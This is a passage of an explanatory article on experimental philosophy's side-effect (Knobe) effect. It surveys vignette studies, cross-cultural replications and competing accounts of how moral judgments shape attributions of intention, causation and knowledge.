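# How moral judgments shape answers to factual-sounding questions about intention, cause and the true self

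## Factual questions whose answers depend on values

Since the early 2000s, philosophers and psychologists have run many experiments on how moral judgment affects people's answers to questions that do not appear to be moral, such as whether someone acted intentionally, what caused an accident, or what a person is really like deep down. People's answers shift with whether they think the conduct is good or bad, even when the other facts in the description stay the same. These results fit poorly with the natural assumption that the answers depend only on the facts of the case and that praise or blame comes afterwards.

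Most of this work belongs to experimental philosophy, which uses scientific methods to test empirical claims made in philosophical arguments. Philosophers have long tested their accounts of a concept against invented cases, usually by consulting their own reactions. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, describe the vignette study as the experimental counterpart of that practice. Participants, mostly laypeople, read a short written story (the vignette) and answer a question or two about it. Researchers have studied intention and causation the most, but they have also reported similar effects on judgments of knowledge, freedom and weakness of will, and even on the use of the word "many".

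### Two stories and one question

Researchers usually write two versions of a story that differ in one feature, typically whether an outcome is good or bad or whether somebody breaks a rule. They keep the rest of the wording as similar as possible. Each participant reads one version, both groups answer the same factual-sounding question, and the researchers compare the two groups' answers.

In a study of intention, *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), participants read about a company chairman who approves a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will also harm the environment or, in the other version, help it. They then say whether he harmed or helped the environment intentionally. *Cause and Norm* (Hitchcock and Knobe, 2009) gives an example about causation, in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's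 desk. The department's rules allow the assistant to do this but not the professor. No pens are left when the receptionist needs to write down a message, and participants say whether one of the two caused the problem. *The True Self* describes the true self as the characteristics that people think make someone who he or she really is deep down. In a study of this, participants might read about a man whose behaviour changes, for the better in one version and for the worse in the other, and say whether the change brought out the person he had been all along.

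The pen story differs slightly from the pattern because the rule-breaker and the rule-follower appear in the same vignette, though each participant still judges only one of them.

The valence of an act or outcome, meaning whether it is good or bad, depends on who is judging. A researcher can change "help" to "harm" in a story, but cannot control whether a participant cares about the environment. Researchers can therefore also test for the same influence by keeping the story fixed and comparing people with different moral views. Knobe reports such a comparison in *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*. Participants read about a doctor who disconnects a dying, unconscious man from a respirator so that he may die with dignity, then chose between saying that the doctor ended the man's life and saying that the doctor allowed it to end. Those who thought euthanasia generally wrong were less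 inclined to choose "allowed". This is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment would provide, because researchers cannot assign people moral views, and opponents of euthanasia may differ from supporters in other ways. But it avoids a problem with paired stories, where changing a word may change the facts as well as the valence.

The chairman does not set out to affect the environment. Knobe's *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations* defines a side effect as an outcome that the agent knows the chosen behaviour will bring about but that is not the purpose of the behaviour. The environmental change fits this definition. Similarly, someone who mows the lawn early on a Sunday to get short grass, knowing that the noise will wake the neighbours, wakes them as a side effect. Before the experiments, philosophers already disagreed about whether side effects can be intentional.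 Alfred Mele had argued that they never are, a view he later withdrew, while Michael Bratman allowed that some are.

The pen story involves two kinds of norm. A statistical norm is what usually happens, as when someone says that yesterday was colder than the norm for the season. A prescriptive norm is what ought to happen. Hitchcock and Knobe include here moral norms, laws and institutional policies, as well as norms of proper functioning, such as that a heart should pump blood. In the story, the professor's act is statistically normal but violates a prescriptive norm, because professors in the department regularly take pens despite repeated emails from the receptionist. Hitchcock and Knobe think that people nonetheless combine both kinds of norm into a single sense of how normal an event is, and their theory of causal judgment uses normality in this combined sense.

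An outcome depends counterfactually on an event if it would not have occurred without that event. The receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had left theirs alone, so the outcome depends equally on both acts, and only the rule distinguishes them. Counterfactual dependence is a good rough test for causation, and courts use it, but an event can cause an outcome that does not depend on it. Suppose an assassin poisons a drink while an accomplice stands ready to do it if the assassin fails. The assassin plainly caused the victim's death, even though the victim would have died anyway.

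### Reading the numbers

In most of these studies each participant sees only one version of the story, a design called "between-subjects". Participants therefore cannot spot what has changed and adjust their answers to look consistent. The drawback is that the two sets of answers come from different people, so researchers assign participants to versions at random to ensure that the groups differ only by chance. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) reports a study that gave the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. To check how well random assignment had worked, the researchers compared their two groups on twenty-two characteristics, from age and income to extraversion. The average ages were 52.7 and 52.8. Only the share of people without children in the household differed significantly at the conventional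 one-in-twenty threshold, and chance alone would produce about one such difference in twenty-two comparisons.

Random assignment makes the groups comparable, but it doesn't ensure that the stories they read are well matched. Sytsma and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment by Nichols and Knobe about a universe where earlier events fix everything that happens. One group read about a man in that universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, and 28% said he was not fully morally responsible. The other group was asked whether anybody in that universe could be fully morally responsible for anything, and 86% said no.

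Nobody answered both questions, but the two groups are comparable, so the gap of 58 percentage points suggests that at least 58% of such people would say no to the general question and yes about the murderer. At most 72% would, because only 72% said yes about him. These are estimates from only 41 participants. With about twenty people in a group, chance alone will often produce a gap of 15 points, but very rarely one of 58. The cause of the gap is harder to identify, because the murderer's story differs from the general question both in being concrete and in containing a horrible crime. There are fewer possible explanations when two versions are almost identical except that one says "help" where the other says "harm".

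Other researchers collect ratings instead of yes-or-no answers. In a common format that Knobe describes, participants choose one of seven points from "definitely disagree" to "definitely agree", with "unsure" in the middle, and researchers compare the averages of two groups. The averages can differ even if neither group agrees with the statement. For example, when an agent adopts a procedure for profit and dismisses another result he knows it will have, people disagree that he was "in favour" of the result if it is good, but their ratings are near the midpoint if it is bad. This shows only that people are less ready to deny that he favoured the bad result, not that they think he did. An average also hides the spread of answers. A mean of four may come from a group in which everyone is unsure, or from one in which half are certain the answer is yes and half are certain it is no.

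Ratings from separate groups are also hard to compare because participants judge what counts as a high rating against some standard, and the two versions may bring different standards to mind. In *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment*, Leong, McKenzie and colleagues (2019) had people judge how large a single number was on a slider from "very very small" (1) to "very very large" (10). People who saw −2 gave it a higher average rating (2.37) than other people gave 2 (1.58). Presumably no participant believed that −2 is the larger number. Seeing −2 probably made people think of negative numbers, among which it is not small, while many of those who saw 2 thought only of positive ones. So a gap between the mean ratings of a harmful act and a helpful one does not by itself show that people would rank them in that order if they saw both. Yes-or-no questions reduce this problem, though people may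 still use different thresholds for "yes". Researchers can also have the same person judge both versions, but that person may then guess what they are testing.

### How values get into an answer

Values can influence a judgment in several ways, most of which are not puzzling. For example, they can determine which question a person asks. Hitchcock and Knobe describe a student who has failed a test and wonders how she might have avoided it. She would not have failed if a lion had eaten the teacher, and she would not have failed if she had drunk less the night before. Both statements may well be true, but she is likely to consider only the one about drinking, because it is the only one she can act on. Her purposes affect which question she asks, but not the answer. Someone with no interest in her grades would still have to agree that both statements are true.

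Values can also change what a person believes happened. Knobe compares this to lawyers in a district attorney's office going through the evidence with the goal of securing a conviction. Psychologists have ample evidence that people do something similar. Someone who dislikes the accused may come to believe that he was at the scene, or that he knew the gun was loaded. The remedy for this kind of error is better evidence. Researchers try to prevent it by stating the relevant facts in the vignette, including what the agent knew and cared about. They may not fully succeed, because every story leaves gaps that participants fill. Some critics hold that people credit the chairman with different attitudes in the two versions. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues write only that his state of mind "seems identical" in both.

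People's values can also affect how they classify an event when they agree about everything that happened. Supporters and opponents of euthanasia can agree that the doctor at the respirator disconnected the machine, that he wanted the man to die, and that the man died, yet disagree about whether he "allowed" the death. In another version of the story, the doctor does the same thing, again hoping for the man's death, but out of contempt for a "bum" who is using up his time. Participants tended to say that this doctor "ended" the man's life. The doctor's reasons are themselves a fact about the case, so comparing the two versions does not fully isolate the effect of values. Research on intention, cause and the true self studies how values affect the classification of agreed facts, which is the influence that philosophers did not expect.

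Whether a remark was cruel or a gift generous obviously depends partly on whether it was bad or good. "Intentionally" and "caused" seem different. In *New experimental challenges to Hindriks*, Cova uses the term "frame-of-mind condition" for the intuition that judging whether someone acted intentionally means judging what was in that person's mind, regardless of the action's moral value. Causation seems even less moral, since it can hold between events that involve no people. Knobe connects such intuitions with a picture of the mind as a kind of university, in which one department works out what happened by observation and theory while another deals with morals.

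On the usual view, a juror first establishes whether the accused caused the death and meant to, and then uses those findings to decide about blame. But if the juror's moral view of the conduct has already affected the finding about intention or cause, that finding is no longer an independent ground for blame.

In one experiment, participants read about a woman who feels good and is satisfied with her life. They tended to agree that she was happy if she was devoted to her children and friends, and to disagree if she was chasing a shallow celebrity existence. How surprising this is depends on what one takes happiness to mean. Sytsma and colleagues point out that psychologists have tended to treat it as a purely descriptive matter of feelings and satisfaction, whereas many philosophers since Aristotle have tied it to living well, a view on which the result need not seem odd.

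Researchers explain such results in three main ways. On the bias account, the concepts are purely descriptive, and people misapply them because of their moral reactions. On the pragmatic account, people use the answer to convey something else, such as blame, or take the question in a sense the researcher did not intend. On the competence account, evaluation is part of using the concept correctly, so people who answer this way are making no mistake. An AI system trained on human answers to factual questions may learn whatever values those answers contain. Whether that would be a fault to correct or part of understanding the words depends on which account is right.

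## Bad side effects are judged intentional, good ones are not

The most studied story in this field is about a company chairman. In 2003 Knobe gave it to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In both versions, the vice-president tells the chairman about a new programme that will increase profits. In the harm version, the programme will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about that and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The help version has almost the same wording, but "help" replaces "harm" and the vice-president joins the two effects with "and" instead of "but".

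Participants rated how much blame or praise the chairman deserved, from 0 to 6, and said whether he had harmed or helped the environment intentionally. In the harm group 82% said he had, while in the help group 77% said he had not. Most people in the two groups gave opposite answers, even though in both versions the chairman foresees the effect and says he doesn't care about it. Researchers call this the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect.

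The result contradicted Knobe's own earlier work. In 1997 he and the psychologist Bertram Malle concluded that people call an effect intentional only if the agent was trying to bring it about. The chairman is trying to make money, so on that view both groups should have said no.

To check whether the result depended on peculiar ideas about corporations or pollution, Knobe gave 42 people a second story, in which a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send a squad to the top of Thompson Hill. In one version, the move puts the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and some of them die. In the other, it takes them out of the line of fire, and they escape. In both, the lieutenant knows this will happen but says he only cares about taking the hill. The pattern was the same, with 77% saying that he intentionally put the soldiers in the line of fire but only 30% saying that he intentionally took them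 out of it.

Across the two stories, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4. People who gave more blame or praise were more likely to call the side effect intentional, with a correlation of 0.53. Knobe suggested that the asymmetry between blame and praise may explain the asymmetry in "intentionally". The correlation is weak support for this because it pools the harm and help groups. The harm group scored higher on both questions, which alone would produce a correlation even if no individual's view about blame affected their answer about intention.

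### A random sample of Germans

Knobe's result has held up well, although his original study surveyed only a few dozen people in a park, which is weak evidence about people in general. Many Labs 2, a 2018 project that repeated well-known psychology experiments in many laboratories, found a gap of 1.75 standard deviations between the two groups, compared with 1.45 in the original study.

The German study described earlier, with its random sample of 2,295 people, gives the most precise figures. Schmidt-Petri and colleagues found that 90.5% of the harm group said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while 7.5% of the help group said he helped it intentionally. The gap is 83 percentage points, with a margin of error of about two points. Only one earlier study of the same story found a lower figure for help, and none found a higher figure for harm.

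It isn't clear why the German gap is so large. Earlier researchers mostly questioned whoever was available, often students, and in many cases so few of them that the true figures could have been close to the German ones. The wording also differed slightly, because Schmidt-Petri and colleagues shortened the story to fit the survey's limit on question length and translated "intentionally" as "absichtlich". The shortening is unlikely to have created the effect. Bauer (2024) presents results from one group of students in a class at the University of Oldenburg, who used a fuller German translation on campus and also found the usual pattern, though with only about fifty people.

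The Germans rated blame and praise from 1 (none) to 6. Blame averaged 5.18 and praise 2.44. The sample was also large enough to compare people who had read the same version, which avoids the problem with Knobe's correlation. In the harm group, those who said that the chairman acted intentionally gave him an average of 5.34 for blame, and the 110 who said that he did not gave him 3.70. In the help group, the averages for praise were 3.90 and 2.32. Judgments of intention are therefore correlated with blame and praise even among people who have read the same words, although this doesn't tell us which influences the other. People who denied that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally still gave him a fair amount of blame.

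The survey data already included background information about participants, so Schmidt-Petri and colleagues could check whether some kinds of people answer differently. The table shows their estimates of how many percentage points each characteristic adds to or subtracts from the share saying "intentionally", with the other characteristics held constant. A negative number in the last column means a weaker side-effect effect.

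| Characteristic | Harm version | Help version | Gap between versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-generation immigrant (compared with natives) | −9.6 | +10.7 | −20.3 |
| Child under nine at home (compared with no children) | −1.4 | +11.6 | −13.0 |
| Managerial position | +4.6 | −6.0 | +10.7 |
| Member of a religious community | −5.3 | +1.8 | −7.1 |
| Woman | +2.5 | −2.2 | +4.7 |

None of the five personality traits in the survey, such as extraversion and agreeableness, made a significant difference to these answers.

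Schmidt-Petri and colleagues did not correct for the number of tests they ran, and they offer the results as hypotheses for others to check. With eighteen comparisons, about one would pass the usual threshold by chance. The differences for immigrants and managers are the most reliable, since they pass a much stricter threshold and also appear in a simpler analysis that keeps only the strongest predictors. Neither religion nor gender is in that simpler analysis. Gender passes only a lenient one-in-ten threshold in the full analysis, although the researchers emphasize it in their conclusions.

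These differences are all small compared with the effect itself. The predicted effect is weakest among religious immigrant men with young children, but even in this group 71% would say "intentionally" for harm and 43% for help. Among native women in management who belong to no religious community, the predicted figures are 97% and 1%, though the researchers warn that they had too few women in this last group to draw firm conclusions about them.

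They suggest that managers may find it easier to see the story from the chairman's point of view. This is an odd explanation for why managers show a stronger effect. If the chairman's state of mind really is the same in both versions, people who understand it better should give more similar answers to the two.

Because some people do not show the effect, and its strength varies between social groups, Schmidt-Petri and colleagues conclude that "one true explanation almost certainly does not exist". This seems to go further than their data. Even if everyone followed a single rule, such as calling a foreseen side effect intentional when it is bad enough, people could still answer differently because they cared about the environment to different degrees or because some knew German less well. The researchers mention moral norms and language skills as possible reasons for the immigrants' answers,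 which fits their finding that the children of immigrants answer much as natives do. The variation does rule out any theory on which everyone must answer alike, since one person in ten says that the chairman did not harm the environment intentionally.

### A colonel in Iran

Rasouli Manesh (2025), in *Examining the reliability of Knobe effect*, did not find the effect among 416 Iranian university students. They read a story in Persian about a colonel at the front, rather than the chairman, who chooses one plan over another. The story had sixteen versions, and 26 students read each one. The versions varied the colonel's aim (to stay alive, to die, to save his comrades or to kill the enemy) and the plan's side effect (a medal or disgrace, for him or for his comrades). In each version, his deputy tells him about the side effect, he doesn't care, and the plan goes ahead with the predicted results.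 The students then said whether he brought about the medal or the disgrace intentionally.

Rasouli Manesh found that the Iranian students' answers differed significantly from both of Knobe's percentages, 82% for harm and 23% for help. This tests whether the students reproduced Knobe's exact figures, but the side-effect effect requires only that people call bad side effects intentional more often than good ones. The published counts show this pattern. Of the 208 students who read about a disgrace, 105 (about half) called it intentional, compared with 73 (about a third) of the 208 who read about a medal.

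The sixteen versions also form eight pairs that differ only in whether the plan brings a medal or disgrace. The disgrace has the higher count in seven pairs, and the eighth is a tie. With only 26 students per version, no pair is convincing by itself, which may be why the effect seemed to be absent from every story. But a gap of 15 points between two groups of 208 would rarely arise by chance, so these students seem to have shown the effect, though much more weakly than the Germans.

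Rasouli Manesh attributes the difference to culture, for example to the value that Iranians place on social responsibility. This may be right, but the study changed the country, the language and the story. The German researchers changed the country and the language but kept the chairman story, and they found a larger effect than Knobe did. The colonel story is therefore a likely cause of the difference. It gives no reason why Plan Alpha would disgrace anyone, and a lost reputation is less obviously a wrong than a damaged environment or a dead soldier. The Iranian participants were also all students whom the researcher could easily reach, while the Germans came from the whole adult population. Giving the chairman story to Iranian students and the colonel story to Germans would show how much of the difference is due to the story.

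### Chiefs, chairmen and co-workers

Better evidence that culture matters comes from a study that kept the story nearly constant. In *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures*, Robbins, Shepard and Rochat (2017) told participants about a leader who approves an agricultural policy purely for profit, knowing that it will harm or help the local environment. One native speaker translated the story into the local language, and another translated it back into English to catch errors. To match local customs, the leader was a chief executive in some places and a village's high chief in others.

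Americans, South Koreans and workers on a Mexican coffee plantation showed the usual effect. Answers in Costa Rica, in Honduras and among Guatemalan migrants in Mexico tended the same way, but these samples had between 17 and 35 people, too few for a clear result. In Samoa and Vanuatu the effect was reversed. Participants there read both versions, and about half gave the same answer to each. Of those who gave different answers, 73% in Samoa and 64% in Vanuatu said that the chief helped the environment intentionally but did not harm it intentionally.

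This seems to depend on a chief's standing in the two island societies. The title "high chief" does not explain it. When Robbins and colleagues gave the chief's story to 56 American students, 82% called the harm intentional and 14% the help, almost exactly as with a chief executive. Some of the islanders also read about a commoner who made the same decision. In Samoa, 92% said that the chief helped intentionally, but only 42% said this of the commoner. In Vanuatu the figures were 89% and 56%. Answers about harm did not depend on rank. Robbins and colleagues suggest that blame works differently in such places because it implies punishment, and punishing people is normally up to the chiefs.

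Status may matter in the United States as well, though there it affected the answers about harm. When the decision-maker was a co-worker instead of a chief executive, the share of American students who called the harm intentional fell from 92% to 52%, while the share for help hardly changed. Only twelve students read the harm version with the chief executive, so the size of this drop is very uncertain. The explanation in terms of chiefs also does not fit the Costa Rican participants, who live under a chief too but did not reverse the effect, though there were only 21 of them.

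The evidence about India is mixed. Robbins and colleagues mention an early study in which Knobe and Burra translated the chairman story into Hindi and found the usual effect among 61 Hindi-speaking students at Princeton and Yale. A later study by Clark and colleagues suggests that the effect is reversed in India itself, whether participants read the story in Hindi or English. If so, translation probably doesn't explain the difference, and Hindi speakers at American universities may not be representative of people in India.

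Knobe has since argued that philosophical intuitions are surprisingly stable across demographic groups. The side-effect effect holds in many of the groups that researchers have tested, but not in Samoa, Vanuatu and perhaps India. Values could still play a part in the answers where the effect reverses. In Samoa and Vanuatu, answers about intention changed with whether the outcome was good and with who brought it about, and people who praised the leader more were more likely to say that he helped intentionally.

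### Children and company boards

Young children show the effect too, so it does not depend on adult opinions about big business. Robbins and colleagues cite an experiment that found it in children as young as four. Rakoczy, Behne and colleagues (2015), in *The Side-Effect Effect in Children Is Robust*, tested four- and five-year-olds with stories in which a side effect either respected a norm or broke one. The children were more likely to call the side effect intentional when it broke the norm, and it made no difference whether the norm was moral or merely conventional.

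The effect also appears when the agent is a group. *The Group Knobe Effect* (Michael and Szigeti, 2018) replaced the chairman with the company's board, which replies that "we" don't care about the environment. Participants rated from 0 to 8 how far they agreed that the board harmed or helped the environment intentionally. In the harm version 97% agreed, compared with 21% in the help version. The studies by Knobe and by Schmidt-Petri and colleagues had asked the same people about blame or praise first and then about intention, which might have prompted people to justify their blame by saying "intentionally". Michael and Szigeti put the two questions to different people and still found the effect.

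Michael and Szigeti changed the story again because people might hear "the board" as shorthand for its members, each of whom doesn't care about the environment. In the new version, which drops the remark about not caring, every member of the board personally opposes the programme and tries to prevent it, but the interests of the company and its shareholders prevail and the board adopts it. Among 102 new participants, 76% still agreed that the board harmed the environment intentionally, and 23% agreed that it helped intentionally.

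### How a side effect has to be bad

Damaging the environment and getting soldiers killed are both morally bad, so these stories can't show whether a side effect must be *morally* bad for people to call it intentional. The children's answers suggest that breaking a mere convention can be enough.

Knobe tested the idea further with a story set in Nazi Germany. The head of a company makes changes to increase profits. He knows that they will also violate a law whose purpose is to identify people by race so that the state can send them to concentration camps. In a second version, the changes fulfil the law's requirements. Most participants who read the first version said that he violated the law intentionally, and most who read the second said that he did not fulfil it intentionally. Presumably almost all of them thought it better to violate such a law than to obey it, so their answers did not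 follow their considered view of what was good. Breaking a rule may make an act stand out as a violation even to people who reject the rule.

Other stories involve bad side effects that break no rule. Knobe and Mendlow wrote about the president of a computer company who approves a plan that will increase sales in one state and reduce them, by a smaller amount, in another. Most participants said that she reduced those sales intentionally, but gave her little blame for it. This counts against any theory on which people say "intentionally" only in order to blame. Knobe also found an asymmetry, though a smaller one, in a story about a film company whose new policy will make its films artistically worse in one version and better in the other.

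Side effects that are bad only for the agent may also be judged intentional. Rasouli Manesh mentions a case in which someone has to pay extra for an ice cream. People say that the buyer paid extra intentionally, but they do not say this of a benefit that comes free with a purchase. The comparison is imperfect because handing over the money is arguably part of how one gets the ice cream, not a side effect. The Iranian stories about the colonel avoid this problem. When the plan affected only his own reputation, 54 of 104 students called his disgrace intentional and 36 of 104 called his medal intentional. When it affected his comrades, the counts were 51 and 37. The asymmetry was at least as large when the colonel harmed only himself, which suggests that the effect does not require wronging someone else.

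### From "intentionally" to "knew"

The asymmetry extends to other words. In 2010 the philosophers James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter asked people whether the chairman *knew* that the programme would harm, or help, the environment. In both cases people tended to agree that he knew, but they agreed more strongly about harm. Philosophers call this the epistemic side-effect effect.

The effect on judgments of knowledge is in some ways stranger than the original effect on judgments of intention. The word "intentionally" could conceivably have always had some connection with blame, but knowledge, on most accounts, depends on what a person believes, whether it is true and how good the evidence is. In both versions of the story, the vice-president tells the chairman what will happen, and it happens. If the chairman's evidence is good enough for him to know that the programme will do harm, it would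 seem good enough for him to know that it will help.

The review *Moral judgment as information processing* adds that people more often say the executive intended the outcome, decided to bring it about and was in favour of it when the outcome is harmful than when it is helpful. Robbins and colleagues list similar results for belief, awareness, desire and even remembering. Many of these experiments reuse the chairman story, so they are not fully independent of one another. Still, they make it harder to attribute the original result to a peculiarity of the word "intentionally", because that would not explain the similar result for "knew".

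## What people may be tracking when they say intentionally

To explain the chairman results, we need a rule that people might follow, knowingly or not, that gives opposite answers for harm and help. *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (Machery, 2008) lays out Knobe's early proposal as a flowchart. If an effect is good, people ask whether it was a side effect, and if so they call it unintentional. If it isn't good, they ask only whether the agent foresaw it, and if so they call it intentional. The chairman foresees both effects and aims at neither, so by this rule he harms the environment intentionally but does not help it intentionally. Knobe explained the difference by arguing that someone can deserve blame for a harm they merely foresee, but deserves praise for a benefit only if they aim at it.

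Knobe's rule fails on a story by Alfred Mele and the psychologist Fiery Cushman. Ann owns a lot with a pond where mosquitoes breed, and she feels responsible for filling it in. She knows this will sadden the children who look for frogs there. She likes the children and says she will definitely regret it. Because she foresees a bad effect, the rule implies that she makes the children sad intentionally. Most participants said she did not, according to Cova's review *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action*, which has the same title as Machery's article. The agent's attitude to the side effect evidently matters, and later accounts try to account for it.

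### A threshold that moves

Pettit and Knobe, in *The Pervasive Impact of Moral Judgment*, think people judge intention much as they judge whether a drink is warm or cold. People may well call room-temperature coffee cold and room-temperature beer warm, because they compare each drink with the temperature it is supposed to have. On this view, they also place an agent's attitude to an outcome on a scale from con to pro and compare it with a default, the attitude one ought to have to such an outcome. The default is somewhat in favour of good outcomes and somewhat against bad ones. People say "intentionally" if the agent's attitude is at least a little more favourable than the default.

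As an invented example, suppose an agent's attitude toward an outcome can range from −5 (strong opposition) through 0 (indifference) to +5 (strong support). Suppose also that people say "intentionally" when the agent's attitude is at least one point above the default.

| Case | Agent's attitude | Default | Difference | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chairman harms the environment | 0 | −3 | +3 | Intentional |
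| Chairman helps the environment | 0 | +3 | −3 | Not intentional |
| Ann saddens the children | −3 | −2 | −1 | Not intentional |
| Someone sets out to harm the environment | +5 | −3 | +8 | Intentional |
| Someone sets out to help the environment | +5 | +3 | +2 | Intentional |

The chairman is equally indifferent in both versions, but indifference is too favourable an attitude to a harm and not favourable enough to a benefit. As the last two rows show, morality makes little difference in plain cases because anyone trying to bring about an outcome has a more favourable attitude to it than any reasonable default.

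People may judge other words on a similar scale but apply them at a different point on it. In a study by Hugh McCann, 64% of participants said the chairman harmed the environment "intentionally", 42% said he "intended" to harm it, and 27% said harming it was his "intention". The asymmetry can appear even with words that few people apply to the chairman. In another study, 29% said it was his intention to harm the environment, but nobody said it was his intention to help it.

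Pettit and Knobe also derived a new prediction, that if people see an indifferent agent as leaning towards a bad outcome, they should be *less* willing to say that he is "opposed" to it. They gave 56 students a story about an executive who rejects a policy because it would reduce profits and says he doesn't really care what happens to the environment. In one version the policy would also have harmed the environment, and in the other it would have helped. Students were more willing to say that he was opposed to helping (3.4 out of 7) than that he was opposed to harming (2.3). This fits the prediction, though the difference only just reaches statistical significance.

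The default is supposed to come from people's own moral views, so those who care more about the environment should show a larger asymmetry. Cova's *Unconsidered intentional actions* describes a study by David Tannenbaum and colleagues that found this. Participants who regarded the environment as inviolable were more likely than others to say that the chairman harmed it intentionally, and less likely to say that he helped it intentionally.

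Pettit and Knobe expected their hypothesis to be refuted eventually, and their own last experiment produced a result that it does not predict. In one version, a man who wants to defuse a bomb presses random keys, knowing that he has a one in ten million chance of entering the right code. In the other, he wants to detonate it. The 37 students agreed about equally strongly that he wanted to succeed (6.6 for defusing and 6.5 for detonating), but they agreed much more strongly that he *intended* to detonate the bomb (5.6) than that he intended to defuse it (3.8). He desperately wants the outcome in both versions, so changing the default should make no difference. Morality seems to affect how likely success must be before people say that an agent intends an outcome, which is separate from how much the agent wants it.

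Luck raises a similar problem. Jake fires at a target to win a rifle contest and hits the bull's-eye. If he is an expert marksman, 79% say that he hit it intentionally, but only 28% do if his hand slips and the wild shot lands there by luck. If he instead shoots his aunt for her money, 95% say that he killed her intentionally when he is an expert, and 76% do when his hand slips. Jake badly wants the result in all four versions, so a rule about attitudes to side effects cannot explain why more people call a lucky shot intentional when it kills.

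The story about the racial identification law in Nazi Germany is a more direct counterexample. If readers think the executive ought to want to violate such a law, his indifference should fall below the default, and they should call the violation unintentional. But 81% called it intentional.

Cova proposes that the default is set by whichever expectation is most salient, which can include legal expectations and expectations about what people usually want. In Nazi Germany, this may be the expectation that people obey the law. The change also explains the case of the executive who lowers sales in New Jersey, since people expect executives to dislike losing sales. But it makes the account harder to test. Unless researchers can establish in advance which expectation will be most salient, they can explain almost any answer by choosing a suitable one afterwards.

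The philosopher Richard Holton proposed a rule about norms instead. A person violates a norm intentionally if they do so knowingly, but conforms to it intentionally only if they are guided by it. The rule fits the chairman and Nazi law cases, whether or not readers approve of the norm. It does not fit the New Jersey story, because no norm forbids a company from selling less there. The rule also makes no allowance for regret.

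### Costs accepted for a goal

Machery thinks the effect has little to do with morality. On his trade-off hypothesis, people call a side effect intentional when they see it as a cost the agent accepts to gain something. They see environmental damage as a cost of the chairman's profits, so they say he causes it intentionally. They don't see an environmental improvement as a cost, so they say he does not bring it about intentionally.

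Machery's best-known evidence resembles the earlier case of someone who pays extra for an ice cream. Joe wants the largest smoothie a shop sells and doesn't care that it now costs a dollar more. In another version, the drink comes with a commemorative cup. Most people say Joe intentionally paid the extra dollar, but not that he intentionally got the cup, according to Boing Boing's *Intentional action and Asperger Syndrome* (2008). Neither outcome is morally good or bad, so it is hard to see how moral judgment could explain the difference.

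Phelan and Sarkissian (2009), in *Is the 'Trade-off Hypothesis' Worth Trading For?*, offer experimental evidence against Machery. They also suggest that paying the dollar, like paying for the ice cream, may seem like a means, and people generally call means intentional more readily than side effects. The threshold account can also explain the difference if ordinary expectations can set the default. People usually mind paying more and like getting something free, so Joe's indifference is above the default for the dollar and below it for the cup.

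Boing Boing also describes an experiment by Machery and Tiziana Zalla with people who have Asperger syndrome, a mild form of autism. They tended to say that Joe did not pay the extra dollar intentionally. Yet Cova's review cites a study by Zalla and Marion Leboyer in which people with the syndrome did show the usual asymmetry about the chairman. If both findings are right, different processes probably produce the two answers, and the smoothie stories are weak evidence about the chairman. Mallon's *Knobe versus Machery* reproduced the asymmetry in stories that readers cannot plausibly interpret as trade-offs.

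Machery's hypothesis also leaves unclear who has to regard the side effect as a cost. If it is the reader, the hypothesis fails in the Nazi law case, because few readers would regard breaking that law as a cost. If it is the agent, the chairman is a problem, because he says that he doesn't care about the environment at all. So is the terrorist in another story, who planted a bomb in a nightclub to kill Americans. He discovers that his son is inside and reluctantly defuses the bomb, although he thinks it wrong to save the Americans. Saving them is a cost to him, but only 7 of the 30 people Cova asked said that he saved them intentionally. The threshold account predicts this, because people expect anyone to want to save lives and the terrorist strongly opposes saving these. Ann's case is a counterexample on either reading, because both she and the reader would regard the children's sadness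 as a cost, yet most people deny that she caused it intentionally.

### Reasons that the agent ignores

Hindriks, in *Normativity in Action*, keeps the idea that something counts against the act but adds that the agent must disregard it. A normative reason is a consideration that ought to move someone, whether or not it does. On Hindriks's account, people call a side effect intentional if the agent foresees it, believes it is a normative reason against acting, doesn't care and acts anyway. The chairman presumably realises that environmental damage is a reason against the programme, and he ignores it. In the help version he ignores a reason in favour of the programme, which is not enough for people to call the help intentional.

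Hindriks explains the difference by how people assign responsibility. The chairman's indifference is a fault in both versions, but it opens him to blame if he does harm and only deprives him of praise if he does good. A concept that covers indifference to harm but not to benefit would help people decide whom to blame.

Hindriks's rule explains why neither indifference nor badness is enough by itself for people to call an effect intentional. Thomas Nadelhoffer told people about a hunter who shoots a deer, knowing that the noise will frighten off an eagle and not caring. Only 35% said that he made the eagle fly away intentionally, presumably because they saw no reason against frightening it. In a study by Steve Guglielmo and Bertram Malle, 87% said that the usual chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 40% said so when he regarded the harm as unfortunate. Ann and the terrorist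 care about the effects of what they do, so Hindriks can agree with most people that they don't bring about those effects intentionally. Losing a dollar or some sales in New Jersey is also a reason against acting that someone may ignore.

However, a fuller statement of the account that Hindriks gave earlier seems to get the terrorist wrong. One of its conditions makes an effect intentional if the agent expects it and acts in spite of not wanting it, as the terrorist does.

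Hindriks disagrees with Pettit and Knobe about whose values matter. On Pettit and Knobe's threshold account, the observer sets the default. On Hindriks's account, observers only have to work out what the agent believes and cares about, which satisfies the frame-of-mind condition described earlier.

In *Intentional action and the frame-of-mind argument*, Cova tested this with a story in which the agent's values are the opposite of the reader's. Joe grew up in a racist family and thinks it is a duty to rid the world of non-white people, though he is personally indifferent to them. He diverts a runaway trolley to save five white workmen. In one version, the trolley then kills a black workman on the other track. In the second version, the black workman is standing with the five, and Joe saves him too. Joe says he should be glad about the death, or sad about the rescue, but he just doesn't care.

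In his own view, Joe has a reason not to save the workman but no reason not to kill him. If Hindriks is right, people should therefore say that Joe saved the workman intentionally but did not kill him intentionally. Among 100 Americans, however, agreement that Joe acted intentionally was higher for the killing (an average of 4.30 on a seven-point scale) than for the rescue (3.07), even though participants were more likely to think that he saw the rescue as a reason against acting (3.80, compared with 2.16 for the killing).

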